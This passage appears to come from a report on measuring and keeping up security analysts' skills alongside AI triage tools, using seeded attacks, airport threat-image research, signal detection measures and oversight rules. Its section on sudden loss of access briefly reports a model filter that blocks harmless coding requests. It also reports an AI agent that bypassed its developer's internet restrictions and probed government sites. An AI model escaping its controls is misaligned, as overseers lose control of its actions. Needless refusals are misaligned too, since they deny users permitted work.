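A team should mark the investigation as well as the alarm, because analysts can report an attack without understanding how it happened. Of the 22 groups that reported the easier attack, only ten correctly said that the attacker had got in through a weak password. The automatic marking checked for the right network addresses, so it did not measure whether a group had understood the attack, and it counted a mistyped address as a miss. Automatic marking is probably good enough for tracking a team's average, but an experienced colleague should read the reports before anyone draws conclusions about one analyst.

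Seeded cases measure how analysts perform on a normal day, without the extra effort people make in an exam. They don't measure unaided performance if the tool is still on. The team also pays for the time analysts spend investigating attacks that never happened.

### Threat image projection at airports

Airports have used seeded cases for decades. Threat image projection adds a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife to the scan of a real passenger's bag, usually in 1% to 4% of bags. The screener presses a button if the bag looks suspicious. The system then shows whether it had added a threat, and if so, the screener examines the bag again without the added image. The system also alerts screeners when they miss an added threat. British rules provide for the system in cabin bag screening, and the defence company QinetiQ states in *Aviation Security Performance Improvement Using Threat Image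 Projection (TIP)* that it has supported this work for more than 20 years.

Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues report the largest test of whether the scores are valid in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (2025). They analysed 1.2 million projected threats shown to 728 screeners at one European airport between 2015 and 2019, and compared the scores with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners whose projection scores were one standard deviation higher had nearly 50% higher odds of finding the real item. An earlier study they cite found a moderate correlation in one set of data and none in another, so this much larger study is the best evidence that the scores reflect real ability.

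The scores are less informative about one person than about a group. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people and not from chance. Buser and colleagues calculated how many projected threats each screener had to see to reach a given reliability:

| Reliability | First half-year | Last half-year | Average of eight half-years |
|---|---|---|---|
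| 0.7 | 93 | 189 | 125 |
| 0.8 | 159 | 324 | 214 |
| 0.9 | 357 | 728 | 481 |

They consider 0.7 enough for comparing groups but recommend at least 0.8 if the result has consequences for an individual. The average screener at this airport saw 345 projected threats in six months while examining about 12,000 bags. The example team's ten analysts handle only about 600 alerts each in the same period, so 214 seeded cases would add more than a third to each analyst's workload.

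The numbers rose over time because the average score climbed above 90%, which left little room for differences between screeners. The screeners may have become more skilled or learned to recognize the images. The airport replaced at least 10% of its images each year, so some could have stayed in use for years. Buser and colleagues advise replacing the easiest images when the average score approaches 90%. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005) had already recommended using a large, representative image library and pooling enough data for each screener. The scores in that study were reliable for checked bags but not for cabin bags, where high scores may again have hidden differences between screeners.

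Projected threats can also look fake. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, tested 83 screeners on 600 images from a European airport. In about one image in six, the threat lay at an odd angle to the objects around it. This made it easier to spot, but the researchers estimated that removing the flaw would raise the share of missed threats only from 11.7% to 12.8%. The choice of bag mattered more, because the detection rate was about ten percentage points lower when they left out images of uncluttered bags. A terrorist would probably choose a cluttered bag, so projection scores tend to overstate how well screeners would detect real threats. A security team could likewise overestimate its analysts' skill by replaying its seeded attacks on a quiet test machine instead of a busy server.

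A testing programme can also fail for administrative reasons. According to GAO, the TSA turned off threat image projection for an extended period on some new X-ray machines because the software was incompatible. In 2013, nearly 14% of American airports reported no results. The TSA hired a contractor to repeat local staff's covert tests at 40 airports, and concluded that the staff's pass rates were unreliable. FEDweek reports that those rates were probably higher than actual performance. A security team could similarly ask outsiders to repeat a few of its tests.

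### Sessions with the tool switched off

Threat image projection tests screeners with their usual equipment, so it doesn't measure how well they would work without it. The safest way to test analysts without the AI tool is to copy recent alerts into a separate system and add seeded attacks. Analysts first work through a few practice cases to get used to the old search screens again. They then investigate the rest without the AI agent's summaries, rankings or suggested verdicts.

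The team should decide in advance which part of the tool to remove. If the example team removed only the agent, its analysts would investigate their usual queue by hand. If it also removed the filter, they would face ten times as many alerts, and a poor result might reflect the workload more than a lack of skill. Both tests are useful, since a real outage could disable either part, but the team shouldn't combine the results.

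Testing for a lasting loss of skill takes more than one session, because a drop in performance right after analysts lose the tool may come from low motivation or the need to adjust. An analyst who does badly in the first session but recovers by the third probably needed to adjust or refresh a skill she still had, while one who doesn't recover probably needs training. The first session is still the most relevant for planning for a sudden outage, because analysts would have no time to adjust.

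A team can also run these sessions on live alerts, but a colleague with access to the tool should review what the analyst closes. Real outages provide a test that takes less work, as they did in the study of customer-support agents. Few alerts that arrive during an outage will have known answers, so the team may want seeded cases ready to add.

### A judgement before the tool's answer

In some live cases, the system can hide the tool's answer until the analyst has examined the records and entered her own verdict. She then sees the tool's answer and can revise her verdict. Her first verdict shows how well she judges alone, and comparing it with her final one shows what the tool adds.

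Suppose an analyst is right in 80 of 100 cases at first and in 88 after seeing the tool's answers. She may have corrected eight errors and kept all her right answers, or corrected 18 errors and changed ten right answers to wrong ones. The total is the same, but in the second case the tool often leads her to abandon a correct judgement.

The analyst should also state how confident she is in her answers. If her confidence is well above her accuracy, as participants' confidence was on the hardest maths problem in the study by Hümmer and colleagues, she may not notice when she needs help.

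This test takes little extra work because it uses real cases, but an experienced colleague should still establish the correct answers, without seeing the analyst's first answer or the tool's. The analyst's final verdict is unsuitable because she has seen the tool's answer by then. She may also make less effort if she knows that the tool's answer is coming, as in the mammogram experiment described earlier, so the system could withhold it altogether in a random selection of cases.

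Analysts may find the extra step annoying. Riva and colleagues cite a study in which deliberate friction of this kind reduced over-reliance on AI advice, but users liked it less. The step may also improve the behaviour the team is trying to measure, so results from these cases may not represent the rest of the analyst's work.

### Cases where the tool is deliberately wrong

An analyst may work well alone and still accept a wrong answer from the tool. To test whether she checks the tool's work, the team takes a case with a known answer and changes the tool's report. The team might add a false claim, like the Lisbon holiday in the earlier example, to test for errors of commission, or leave out something true, like the second infected laptop, to test for errors of omission.

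The errors should resemble mistakes the tool has made, and most of the reports should be accurate. If half the reports are wrong, analysts will soon distrust all of them and check more carefully than usual. The team should score both the analyst's verdict and whether she finds the faulty claim, because she may reach the right verdict by luck.

The result is most useful alongside an unaided test on similar cases. An analyst who solves the cases alone but accepts the wrong reports has the skill but doesn't use it, so the team should look at her workload and at how the team presents the tool's output. An analyst who fails both tests probably needs training in the work itself. One who catches the errors but struggles alone may be relying on evidence the tool has gathered, which she wouldn't have in an outage.

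One drawback of this test is a loss of trust, since some analysts will resent reports that the team has falsified. Anyone who accepts a false claim may also remember it as true, so the team should explain the error the same day. It should run the test on copies of past cases unless it can correct the report before anyone acts on it.

### What work logs add

Most tools record what analysts do with their output. A common measure is how often an analyst agrees with the tool, but this means little unless the team knows whether the tool was right. Suppose two analysts each handle 100 cases, in which the tool is right 90 times and wrong ten times:

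| | First analyst | Second analyst |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees when the tool is right | 90 of 90 | 85 of 90 |
| Agrees when the tool is wrong | 5 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Overall agreement | 95% | 95% |
| Correct verdicts | 95 | 85 |

Two analysts could each review the same 100 cases, 10 of which the tool gets wrong, and both agree with the tool 95% of the time. The first might correct five of its errors, while the second corrects none and rejects five right answers. The team can separate corrected errors from rejected right answers only when it knows the answers, so the logs can't replace seeded cases.

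Other measures are just as ambiguous. An analyst may override the tool less often because she has stopped checking it or because the tool has improved. She may close a case in two minutes because she skimmed it or because she has seen 50 like it. She may open every piece of evidence and read none of it, or open very little because the tool's report already includes the relevant records.

A change in these figures is therefore a reason to test an analyst, but it doesn't show that she has lost skill. For example, if she used to override 8% of the tool's reports on suspicious logins and now overrides 1%, the team could test her with some wrong reports about logins. It should compare her with her own past record on the same type of alert rather than with colleagues, who may handle different cases. It shouldn't set targets for these figures, because analysts can easily meet them by opening more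 files without reading them.

Logs are better at recording practice, including how many investigations of each type an analyst has completed without the tool and when she last did one. They cost little and cover every shift, so a team can use them to decide whom to test first.

### How many cases a test needs

Small tests miss substantial losses. Suppose a team wants to detect a fall in the share of attacks its analysts catch from 90% to 80%. It accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm when nothing has changed, and it wants 80% power, meaning that it would detect a real fall of this size four times in five. If p₁ and p₂ are the two detection rates, the number of attacks it needs in each period is

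n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

With 0.90 and 0.80, this gives 7.84 × 0.25 / 0.01 = 196, or about 200 attacks before the change and 200 after. If each investigation takes 15 minutes, 200 attacks take 50 hours, or five hours for each of ten analysts. With only 100 attacks in each period, the team would have about an even chance of detecting the fall from 90% to 80%. To detect a fall from 90% to 85%, it would need about 680 in each period.

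The formula assumes that every result is independent, but results from the same analyst tend to be alike. To allow for this, the team multiplies the number of cases by

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of cases per analyst and ρ is the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between analysts. If ρ is 0.05 and 20 analysts judge 19 cases each, the multiplier is 1.9 and the team needs 380 cases in each period instead of 200. If different people took the two tests, a team of ten could not realistically reach the same precision, even with hundreds of cases per analyst. A small team should therefore test the same people both times. The differences between them then largely cancel out, as long as their skills change by similar amounts.

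The team also needs a variety of cases. If all ten analysts judge the same 20 attacks, the team gets 200 results, but two or three unusual attacks could distort them.

Tests of this size can measure a team's average but not each analyst's ability. If an analyst catches 16 of 20 attacks, the 95% margin of error is about 17 percentage points, so she could easily be as good as a colleague who catches 18.

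### Separating lost skill from greater caution

An analyst's detection rate can fall because she is less able to tell attacks from harmless activity, or because she wants stronger evidence before she calls something an attack. The false alarm rate helps to separate these two causes, so a test needs harmless cases as well as attacks. Buser and colleagues could not separate them because the airport's system recorded only the total number of bags that screeners rejected, many of them for reasons such as oversized bottles of liquid.

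Signal detection theory assumes that people weigh up the evidence in each case and raise an alarm when it passes a threshold. The ability to separate attacks from harmless cases is called sensitivity, or d':

d' = z(H) − z(F)

H is the detection rate, also called the hit rate, and F is the false alarm rate. The function z converts a percentage into standard deviations from the middle of a normal curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(90%) is 1.28. The response threshold is c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2, and a higher value means the analyst is more reluctant to raise an alarm.

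| | Hits | False alarms | d' | Threshold c | dₐ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 90% | 10% | 2.56 | 0 | 2.43 |
| Fewer hits, fewer false alarms | 80% | 5% | 2.49 | 0.40 | 2.10 |
| Fewer hits, more false alarms | 80% | 20% | 1.68 | 0 | 1.60 |

In the second row, d' has barely changed and the threshold has risen, so the analyst seems mostly to have become more cautious. In the third row, the threshold is the same but d' has dropped by about a third, so she is worse at telling attacks from harmless activity. The two cases would look identical from the hit rate alone.

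The last column is there because d' can mislead. It assumes that the evidence varies as much among attacks as among harmless cases. Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger (2019), in *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*, asked 31 airport screeners to judge 128 X-ray images, sometimes normally and sometimes with instructions to raise the alarm more readily. The instructions should have changed only the threshold, but d' fell as well. Another measure stayed constant:

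dₐ = √(2 / (1 + s²)) × [z(H) − s × z(F)]

Here s is the spread of the evidence among harmless cases divided by its spread among threats. A value of 0.6 fitted this experiment, and a later one with 124 screeners gave 0.5. The researchers recommend calculating dₐ with s = 0.5 alongside d'. The evidence probably varies more among threats because some prohibited items are much harder to recognise than others. Network attacks also vary in difficulty, so the same problem may well affect security analysts.

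Greater caution explains less of the change in the second row with s = 0.5 than with d'. With s = 0.5, caution alone would have reduced hits from 90% to about 86%, and the other six points would be lost ability. With d', caution alone would have reduced hits to 82%, leaving only two points of lost ability. A team can estimate s for its own analysts from their confidence ratings, as Sterchi and colleagues did in the later experiment.

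These measures also need many cases. With 100 attacks and 100 harmless cases, a d' of 2.56 has a 95% margin of error of about 0.5. The team could probably detect the drop to 1.68, but a change of a few tenths could be due to chance.

### What can distort the results

Each round of the test should have the same share of attacks, because people miss more attacks when attacks are rare. The cases should also be equally difficult from round to round. If a team adds only the newest attacks to each round, scores may fall even though its analysts are as good as ever. The team can check for this by including a few identical cases in every round, provided that analysts never learn the answers.

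Staff turnover can look like a loss of skill. Suppose ten analysts each catch 90% of attacks, and three of them leave. If their replacements each catch 60%, the team's average falls to 81%, although nobody has lost any skill. The team should report results for analysts who took both tests separately from results for newcomers.

In sessions without the tool, trouble with the old software can also look like lost skill. An analyst who can't remember where to find the login records may still know what to look for in them. Practice cases help, and so does including a few very easy attacks in the test. If an analyst is slow or fails on the easy attacks, the software is a likely cause.

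Practice on the test can hide a decline in skill, as the TSA's practice runs and the airport's reused images suggest. Analysts may also recognise seeded cases, perhaps from a colleague's remark, and try harder than usual. After each round, the team can show analysts a mix of seeded and ordinary cases and ask them to guess which were seeded. If they do much better than chance, their test scores probably overstate their everyday performance.

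### Consent, appraisal and real responses

Staff should know that the team uses seeded cases, but not when one will arrive. The airport screeners in Buser and colleagues' study knew that the system monitored their performance, and their scores still predicted the results of covert tests. Asking each analyst for consent offers limited protection, because an employee may find it hard to refuse her manager. The team can protect analysts better by agreeing on the rules with staff or their representatives before testing begins. The rules should cover who sees individual results, how long the organisation keeps them and what happens after a poor result. The organisation also needs to check local employment and privacy law, because tests and work logs both involve monitoring staff.

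Airports use such results to judge individuals. According to Buser and colleagues, European rules require extra training for screeners whose projection scores fall below a set level, and some airports reward or penalise people for their scores. American officers who fail a covert test can't return to the duty they failed until they complete remedial training. Officers told the TSA that some parts of its annual tests made them anxious and affected their performance, so the agency introduced the practice runs.

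A security team has a weaker basis for such decisions, because it can rarely give each analyst the roughly 200 seeded cases needed for a reliable score. Linking pay or promotion to the results would also give analysts a reason to hunt for seeds and warn each other about them. Poor results should at first lead only to more cases or an offer of training. If an organisation wants a formal qualification test, it should announce the test in advance and keep it separate from seeded cases.

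Seeded attacks can also cause real damage. An analyst who believes an attack is genuine may disconnect a server, lock an employee's account or call the police, and automatic defences may act sooner. A shadow network avoids most of this risk. In live work, at least one senior person on each shift should have a list of the seeds and the authority to stop the test, and analysts should be required to contact that person before taking disruptive action. Automatic responses need a similar safeguard, which must not visibly mark the case. After the analyst gives her verdict, the system can reveal the seed, as airport screening systems do.

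Analysts who know about the tests may also dismiss a real attack as one of them, which is just as dangerous. They should therefore treat every case as real until the person with the list says otherwise. That person should check the details against the list before answering, because a real attack may arrive during a test and look much like the seeded one. The airport screeners take a second look at each bag for the same reason. The team should also remove seeded cases from its records afterwards, so that they don't inflate its attack figures or end up in the tool's training data.

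## Which skills to keep in practice, and how

Testing analysts without the tool may reveal more weak skills than a team has time to restore. The team then has to decide which skills every analyst should keep, which a few specialists can keep for everyone else, and which it can let go.

### The case for letting skills lapse

Many skills have lapsed without harm. Few analysts need to decode network traffic byte by byte now that software does it reliably, and pupils who used calculators generally got better at mathematics. Practising an old skill also takes time away from live alerts or from learning something new, such as how attackers abuse cloud accounts.

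As tools improve, practice looks less worthwhile. If the next model makes half as many mistakes, an analyst will correct it half as often, but keeping up her skill will take as much time as before. A team can also prepare for an outage by paying for a second tool, which may be cheaper than keeping ten people able to work without AI.

These arguments are most convincing for tasks like arithmetic, where the right answer never changes and nobody is trying to cause errors. But attackers adapt their methods to a detector, so even a much better tool will tend to fail on new attacks. In *Security Skills Gap to Leave One-Third of Senior Roles Vacant by 2028*, D’Hoinne and Shoard argue that complete automation is impossible, partly because it would require flawless accuracy. I think that standard is too strict, since analysts miss attacks too. A better objection is that someone has to notice when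 the tool gets worse, which requires people who can judge alerts themselves.

A second AI tool can keep the team working through an outage, but it only partly replaces people who have kept their analytic skills in practice. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) warn in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* that agents built on similar models can fail on the same inputs.

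### When access to a tool ends suddenly

Two events in 2026 showed how quickly an AI company can withdraw a model, but they affected different people.

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use and gave a small number of partners Claude Mythos 5, which has the same underlying model but fewer safeguards, for defensive cybersecurity. Three days later, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government ordered the company to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone, including Americans and the partners using Mythos 5 for cybersecurity.

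Some American organisations regained Mythos 5 after the government approved it on 26 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, after 19 days. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the returned model's new filter, which blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, and passes blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. A security team could therefore regain access and find that the model no longer did some of the work it had done before.

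The suspension probably did little harm to most security teams. The models were three days old, so few teams could have come to depend on them, and Anthropic's other models stayed available. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5*, a law firm's note, describes the suspension as the first known American use of export controls of this kind, so there are no known earlier cases to help estimate how often it might happen again. But *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, so the risk isn't confined to one supplier.

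OpenAI's pause in September is weaker evidence of this risk, because it seems to have affected the company's own use of its models rather than customers' access. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused training, evaluation and tool-based use of its most capable models after an agent bypassed the company's internet restrictions. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as resuming training and "internal inference" on 1 October, and mentions no customers losing access. After an earlier incident in July, OpenAI had likewise stopped some use of its frontier models in its research clusters.

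OpenAI expects to "hit pause" again, according to *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026). This pause apparently did not affect customers, but a future one could.

A second supplier would have been enough for most teams in June. It would help less if a government restricted several suppliers at once, or if an intrusion forced a team to disconnect its network from outside services. In those cases, the team would need a model that runs on its own machines or people who can do the work.

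### Choosing which skills to keep

A team can ask four questions about each skill:

1. How likely is the tool to be absent or wrong when the team needs it?
2. How much harm follows if nobody can step in?
3. How fast does the skill fade without practice?
4. How long does it take to rebuild?

If analysts can relearn a skill before its absence does serious harm, the team can let it lapse and keep good written instructions. For example, if a team can manage for a week without a monthly report, and somebody could relearn how to compile it by hand in two days, the team doesn't need to practice regularly.

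This reasoning applies when a tool is unavailable, because everybody notices an outage. When a tool gives wrong results, the team may not realize that it needs the skill, and so may never start to rebuild it. Analysts therefore need to keep practicing the skills for finding the tool's mistakes, even if they could relearn them fairly quickly.

The table applies the four questions to three skills. The entries are estimates for a team like the example team, since nobody has measured how fast these skills fade.

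| | Writing log queries | Judging whether an alert is an attack | Reconstructing an intrusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool absent or wrong | Sometimes, but another model can often help | Often wrong on new attacks, usually without any sign | Most likely absent during a serious intrusion, when the team may disconnect it |
| Harm if nobody steps in | Delay, or incomplete evidence | The attack continues unnoticed | The attacker may keep a way back in |
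| Speed of fading | Exact syntax within months | Probably months | Probably months, because most analysts seldom do it |
| Time to rebuild | Days | Months of varied cases | A year or more |
| Who should practise | Two or three people, with a library of saved queries | Every analyst, every week | A small group, every quarter |

Most analysts don't need to stay fluent in **writing log queries**. A query with a typing error usually fails visibly, and the analyst can look up the right command. But a query can run without errors and search the wrong dates or leave out half the company's laptops. Every analyst should therefore be able to read a query and explain what it would miss.

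**Judging whether an alert is an attack** is the skill to protect first. The team uses it to check the tool, label training data and audit closed alerts, so losing it weakens all three. Analysts also can't learn it from a manual during an outage, because they need experience with many harmless alerts as well as attacks.

**Reconstructing an intrusion** means working out how the attacker got in, which machines and accounts they used, and what they took. A company can hire outside specialists for this, which may be cheaper than keeping a large team in practice. But the specialists may take hours or days to start, and they don't know the company's network, so a small group of employees should be able to begin the work. Everyone else should at least know how to avoid destroying evidence.

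The right choice may differ between organisations. A company that must investigate attacks on secret systems might be unable to let outsiders in, so it would need more of its own staff to keep the last skill.

### Trying the case before seeing the answer

For judging alerts, the most promising practice is to have analysts record their verdict before they see the tool's. The evidence comes from other kinds of work, and most of it is indirect. In the logic-puzzle experiment by Wu and colleagues, people who spent more time working alone improved more, but they chose how long to try, so the extra time may not have caused the improvement.

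The experiment provides better evidence about making help slightly harder to get, because it assigned people to groups at random. A solved puzzle earned one point, and each hint took off 0.1 points in one group and 0.18 in another. People with the larger deduction asked for 3.3 hints on average, compared with 6.7 in the other group, although the difference passed only a lenient statistical test. When they later worked alone, they took 87 seconds per puzzle, 25 seconds less than the group with the smaller deduction and about as long as people who had received no hints.

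A security tool could add a similar small obstacle by asking analysts for a provisional verdict and one reason before it opens the AI agent's report. However, the puzzle solvers saw the correct solution after every puzzle, while analysts often never learn whether they were right. The practice would probably teach them less unless an experienced colleague reviewed some cases or the team added seeded ones.

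The main drawback is the extra time. If an investigation takes 15 minutes by hand and nine with the agent, the example team would spend an extra ten hours a month, or one hour per analyst, doing one in ten of its 1,000 alerts by hand. The team should miss few extra attacks, because the analyst sees the tool's answer before she closes the case. Urgent alerts should be exempt, since six minutes can matter when ransomware is spreading.

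### Hints instead of answers

An AI agent could also suggest a next step, such as checking where else an account has logged in, and leave the verdict to the analyst. The results for the hint-giving tutor in the Turkish school experiment suggest that this may protect learning without improving it.

Giving analysts hints instead of finished answers has not been tested as a way to preserve their skill. In the closest security example, an assistant that suggests what information to check improved the decisions of simulated analysts, but this doesn't show whether a person would learn from it. Hints also take longer to use than a finished answer, and a poor hint can send the analyst in the wrong direction. They are probably most useful for junior analysts, who may not know where to start.

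### Scheduled work without the tool

D'Hoinne and Shoard advise security teams to include regular manual verification in initial and continuing training, but they report no test of whether it works. Research on skill decay gives their advice some support, since accuracy fell more slowly in studies where people had occasional chances to use the skill. The colonoscopy studies are less clear, because the doctors in Poland and Japan all continued to do some examinations without AI, but only the Polish doctors got worse.

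In the same research, accuracy fell by an average of 0.08 standard deviations for each month without practice, or about a quarter of a standard deviation after three months and nearly one after a year. If a session restores most of the loss, practising every three months would prevent a large decline. As a rough guide, a team should start with that interval for skills it seldom uses and adjust it according to its test results.

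Analysts can miss more attacks when they work on live alerts without the tool. If the example team handled one in ten alerts this way, those alerts would include nine or ten attacks a month. If analysts catch 90% of attacks with the tool and 85% without it, they would miss about one extra attack every two months. If their unaided rate has already fallen to 70%, they would miss about two extra attacks every month. The team can avoid most of these extra misses by practicing on copies of old cases, or by having a colleague compare each verdict with the tool's before the analyst closes the alert.

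Managers should include their fastest analysts in unaided practice, because an analyst who looks excellent with the agent may need it as much as anyone. When Wu and colleagues predicted people's later unaided performance from their earlier performance, the predictions were too high for those who had used AI and too low for those who hadn't.

### Rotation and simulated incidents

Rotation moves analysts between jobs, such as triage, audits of closed alerts and incident response. It gives people a reason to use skills their usual job no longer requires, and it keeps the team from depending on one expert. But rotation seems untested as a remedy for skill loss caused by AI.

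A slow rotation might do little good. In the skill-decay research, people had lost half of the accuracy they gained from training after about six and a half months, so an analyst who returns to incident response for one month in every twelve may spend much of that month relearning it. Each move also slows the team while the newcomer settles in. Rotating people between two or three related jobs is likely to work better than sending everyone through all of them.

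Simulated incidents suit skills that are important but rarely needed. The team replays a recorded intrusion on a separate copy of its network, switches off the AI agent, and asks a small group to reconstruct what happened. The group then compares its account with the known answer. A mistake in the exercise doesn't cause anyone to miss a real attack, but fewer people are available for live work while it runs. A half-day exercise every quarter for all ten analysts would take about 160 hours a year, plus preparation time, so limiting it to the specialists saves a lot of time.

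The student experiment with replayed network attacks showed that such exercises can measure performance, but it did not test whether they made students better analysts. Exercises based only on old attacks could make staff good at recognising those attacks and little else, so a team should regularly add new attacks.

### Reserved cases and mentoring for juniors

Juniors need routine cases that the tool hasn't already solved. A team can reserve some for them, including harmless ones from closed alerts, and have a senior analyst review the juniors' reasoning. Reviewing 20 cases a month at 15 minutes each takes five hours of the senior analyst's time per junior. On live cases, the senior analyst should check the verdict before the junior closes the case, because beginners will make more mistakes.

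Kessel, in *Why This is the Year Roles Start to Re-Platform*, calls for a structured apprenticeship but gives no evidence of how well one would work. He predicts that entry-level staff will supervise models, validate their output and run simulations instead of filtering alerts. Supervising a model is hard for someone who has never done its work, so the apprenticeship would have to teach investigation first. D'Hoinne and Shoard advise promoting juniors faster, partly because Gartner expects a third of senior security operations roles to stay vacant for more than a year by 2028. Faster promotion may fill those jobs, but it won't give juniors the experience they lack.

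Tsim and colleagues propose a more detailed scheme for medical training, which sorts tasks into four groups for each learner:

| Group | Who does the work | Possible security example |
|---|---|---|
| Substitute | AI does a task that the learner doesn't know how to do | Translating a threat report from Russian |
| Complement | A skilled learner and AI do together what neither could do alone | Searching a year of logs for a subtle pattern |
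| Aid | The learner decides, with critical use of AI support | Investigating a suspicious login |
| Non-negotiable | The learner works with a human expert instead of AI | Judging the first 100 phishing alerts |

As learners gain knowledge, their tasks should move towards greater independence. The scheme is a proposal without data. It is also hard to apply, because learners must know their own limits to put a task in the right group, and beginners tend to overestimate themselves. In one study that Tsim and colleagues cite, 80 teams of medical students diagnosed simulated patients. Their accuracy ranged from 23% to 74%, while their confidence ranged from 71% to 86%. Discussion within the teams narrowed the gap between confidence and accuracy but didn't close it.

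A mentor should therefore do the sorting, at least at first. In security, the "substitute" group also needs care because it contains work whose output the learner can't check, so someone else on the team should be able to.

### How aviation regulators approach manual flying

Airlines have faced the same problem for decades, because the autopilot flies most of a normal flight. *New Guidance for Flight Path Management* (Werfelman, 2022) reports that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) drafted new advice because of persistent weaknesses in how crews managed automation. The draft suggested giving pilots more opportunities to fly by hand. The final version, the FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022), is still current and gives airlines and training centres guidance and recommended practices for manual flying, managing automated systems and monitoring the aircraft.

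The European Union's aviation regulator, EASA, replaced its 2013 bulletin with *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025), which applies to national authorities and aeroplane operators but is not mandatory. According to Swan Fly's *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025), a short third-party summary, EASA recommends that airlines include manual flying in training and, where appropriate, on ordinary flights. It also recommends that they consider workload, weather and airspace complexity, write opportunities for manual flying into their automation policy, and use safety reports and recorded flight data to monitor the results.

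A security team could copy most of this. Its policy might allow analysts to investigate by hand during quiet shifts, but not during a major incident or on alerts about critical servers. A colleague could watch the case with the tool switched on, much as one pilot monitors while the other flies. The team would write down which alert types qualify, so that practice doesn't depend on analysts volunteering.

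Monitoring the results would be harder than in aviation, because flight data can show an unstable approach the same day, while a wrongly closed alert may leave no trace for months. The team would need planted test cases or a colleague's review to find out whether its manual work was safe.

Aviation has binding rules as well as this guidance. The US regulation 14 CFR 121.423, for example, requires airlines to train pilots to fly certain manoeuvres manually, including slow flight and an instrument arrival. Security analysts have no general equivalent. The guidance doesn't prove that practice on ordinary flights preserves skill, and the simulator study of airline pilots suggests that hand-flying alone wouldn't be enough, because the pilots had more trouble with navigation than with the controls. For a security team, the equivalent of hand-flying might be typing a query, and analysts need separate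 practice in reasoning about what to look for.

### What the law and official guidance require

The EU AI Act has the most detailed duties on human oversight, but they apply to AI systems it classes as high-risk. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can understand the systems' limits, stay aware of automation bias, override outputs and stop the system. Article 26 requires organisations that use the systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Under Article 72, providers must collect and analyse data on how a system performs after deployment, which could reveal model decay.

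These duties don't apply yet. An amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

Most threat-detection tools will probably fall outside them even then. Annex III includes safety components of critical digital infrastructure and utilities, but the Act's preamble excludes components used solely for cybersecurity. The credit-scoring entry excludes systems that detect financial fraud, and the Act doesn't cover systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A tool that monitors employees' behaviour to find insider threats might still count as high-risk under the employment heading, so a company should check each tool's purpose.

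The *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023), voluntary guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), advises organisations to define, assess and document operators' proficiency with an AI system and how people oversee it. It also advises them to monitor the system in use and have a way to switch it off. An organisation could include unaided tests in its assessment of operators, though the framework doesn't specify them. In December 2025, NIST published a preliminary draft of a voluntary profile on AI and cybersecurity, which covers the use of AI for cyber defence.

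Neither the EU AI Act nor NIST's framework requires a test of how well analysts work without the tool. A security team that wants such a test has to put it in its own policy. If the team outsources its monitoring, it can ask for the test and the results in its contract with the provider.
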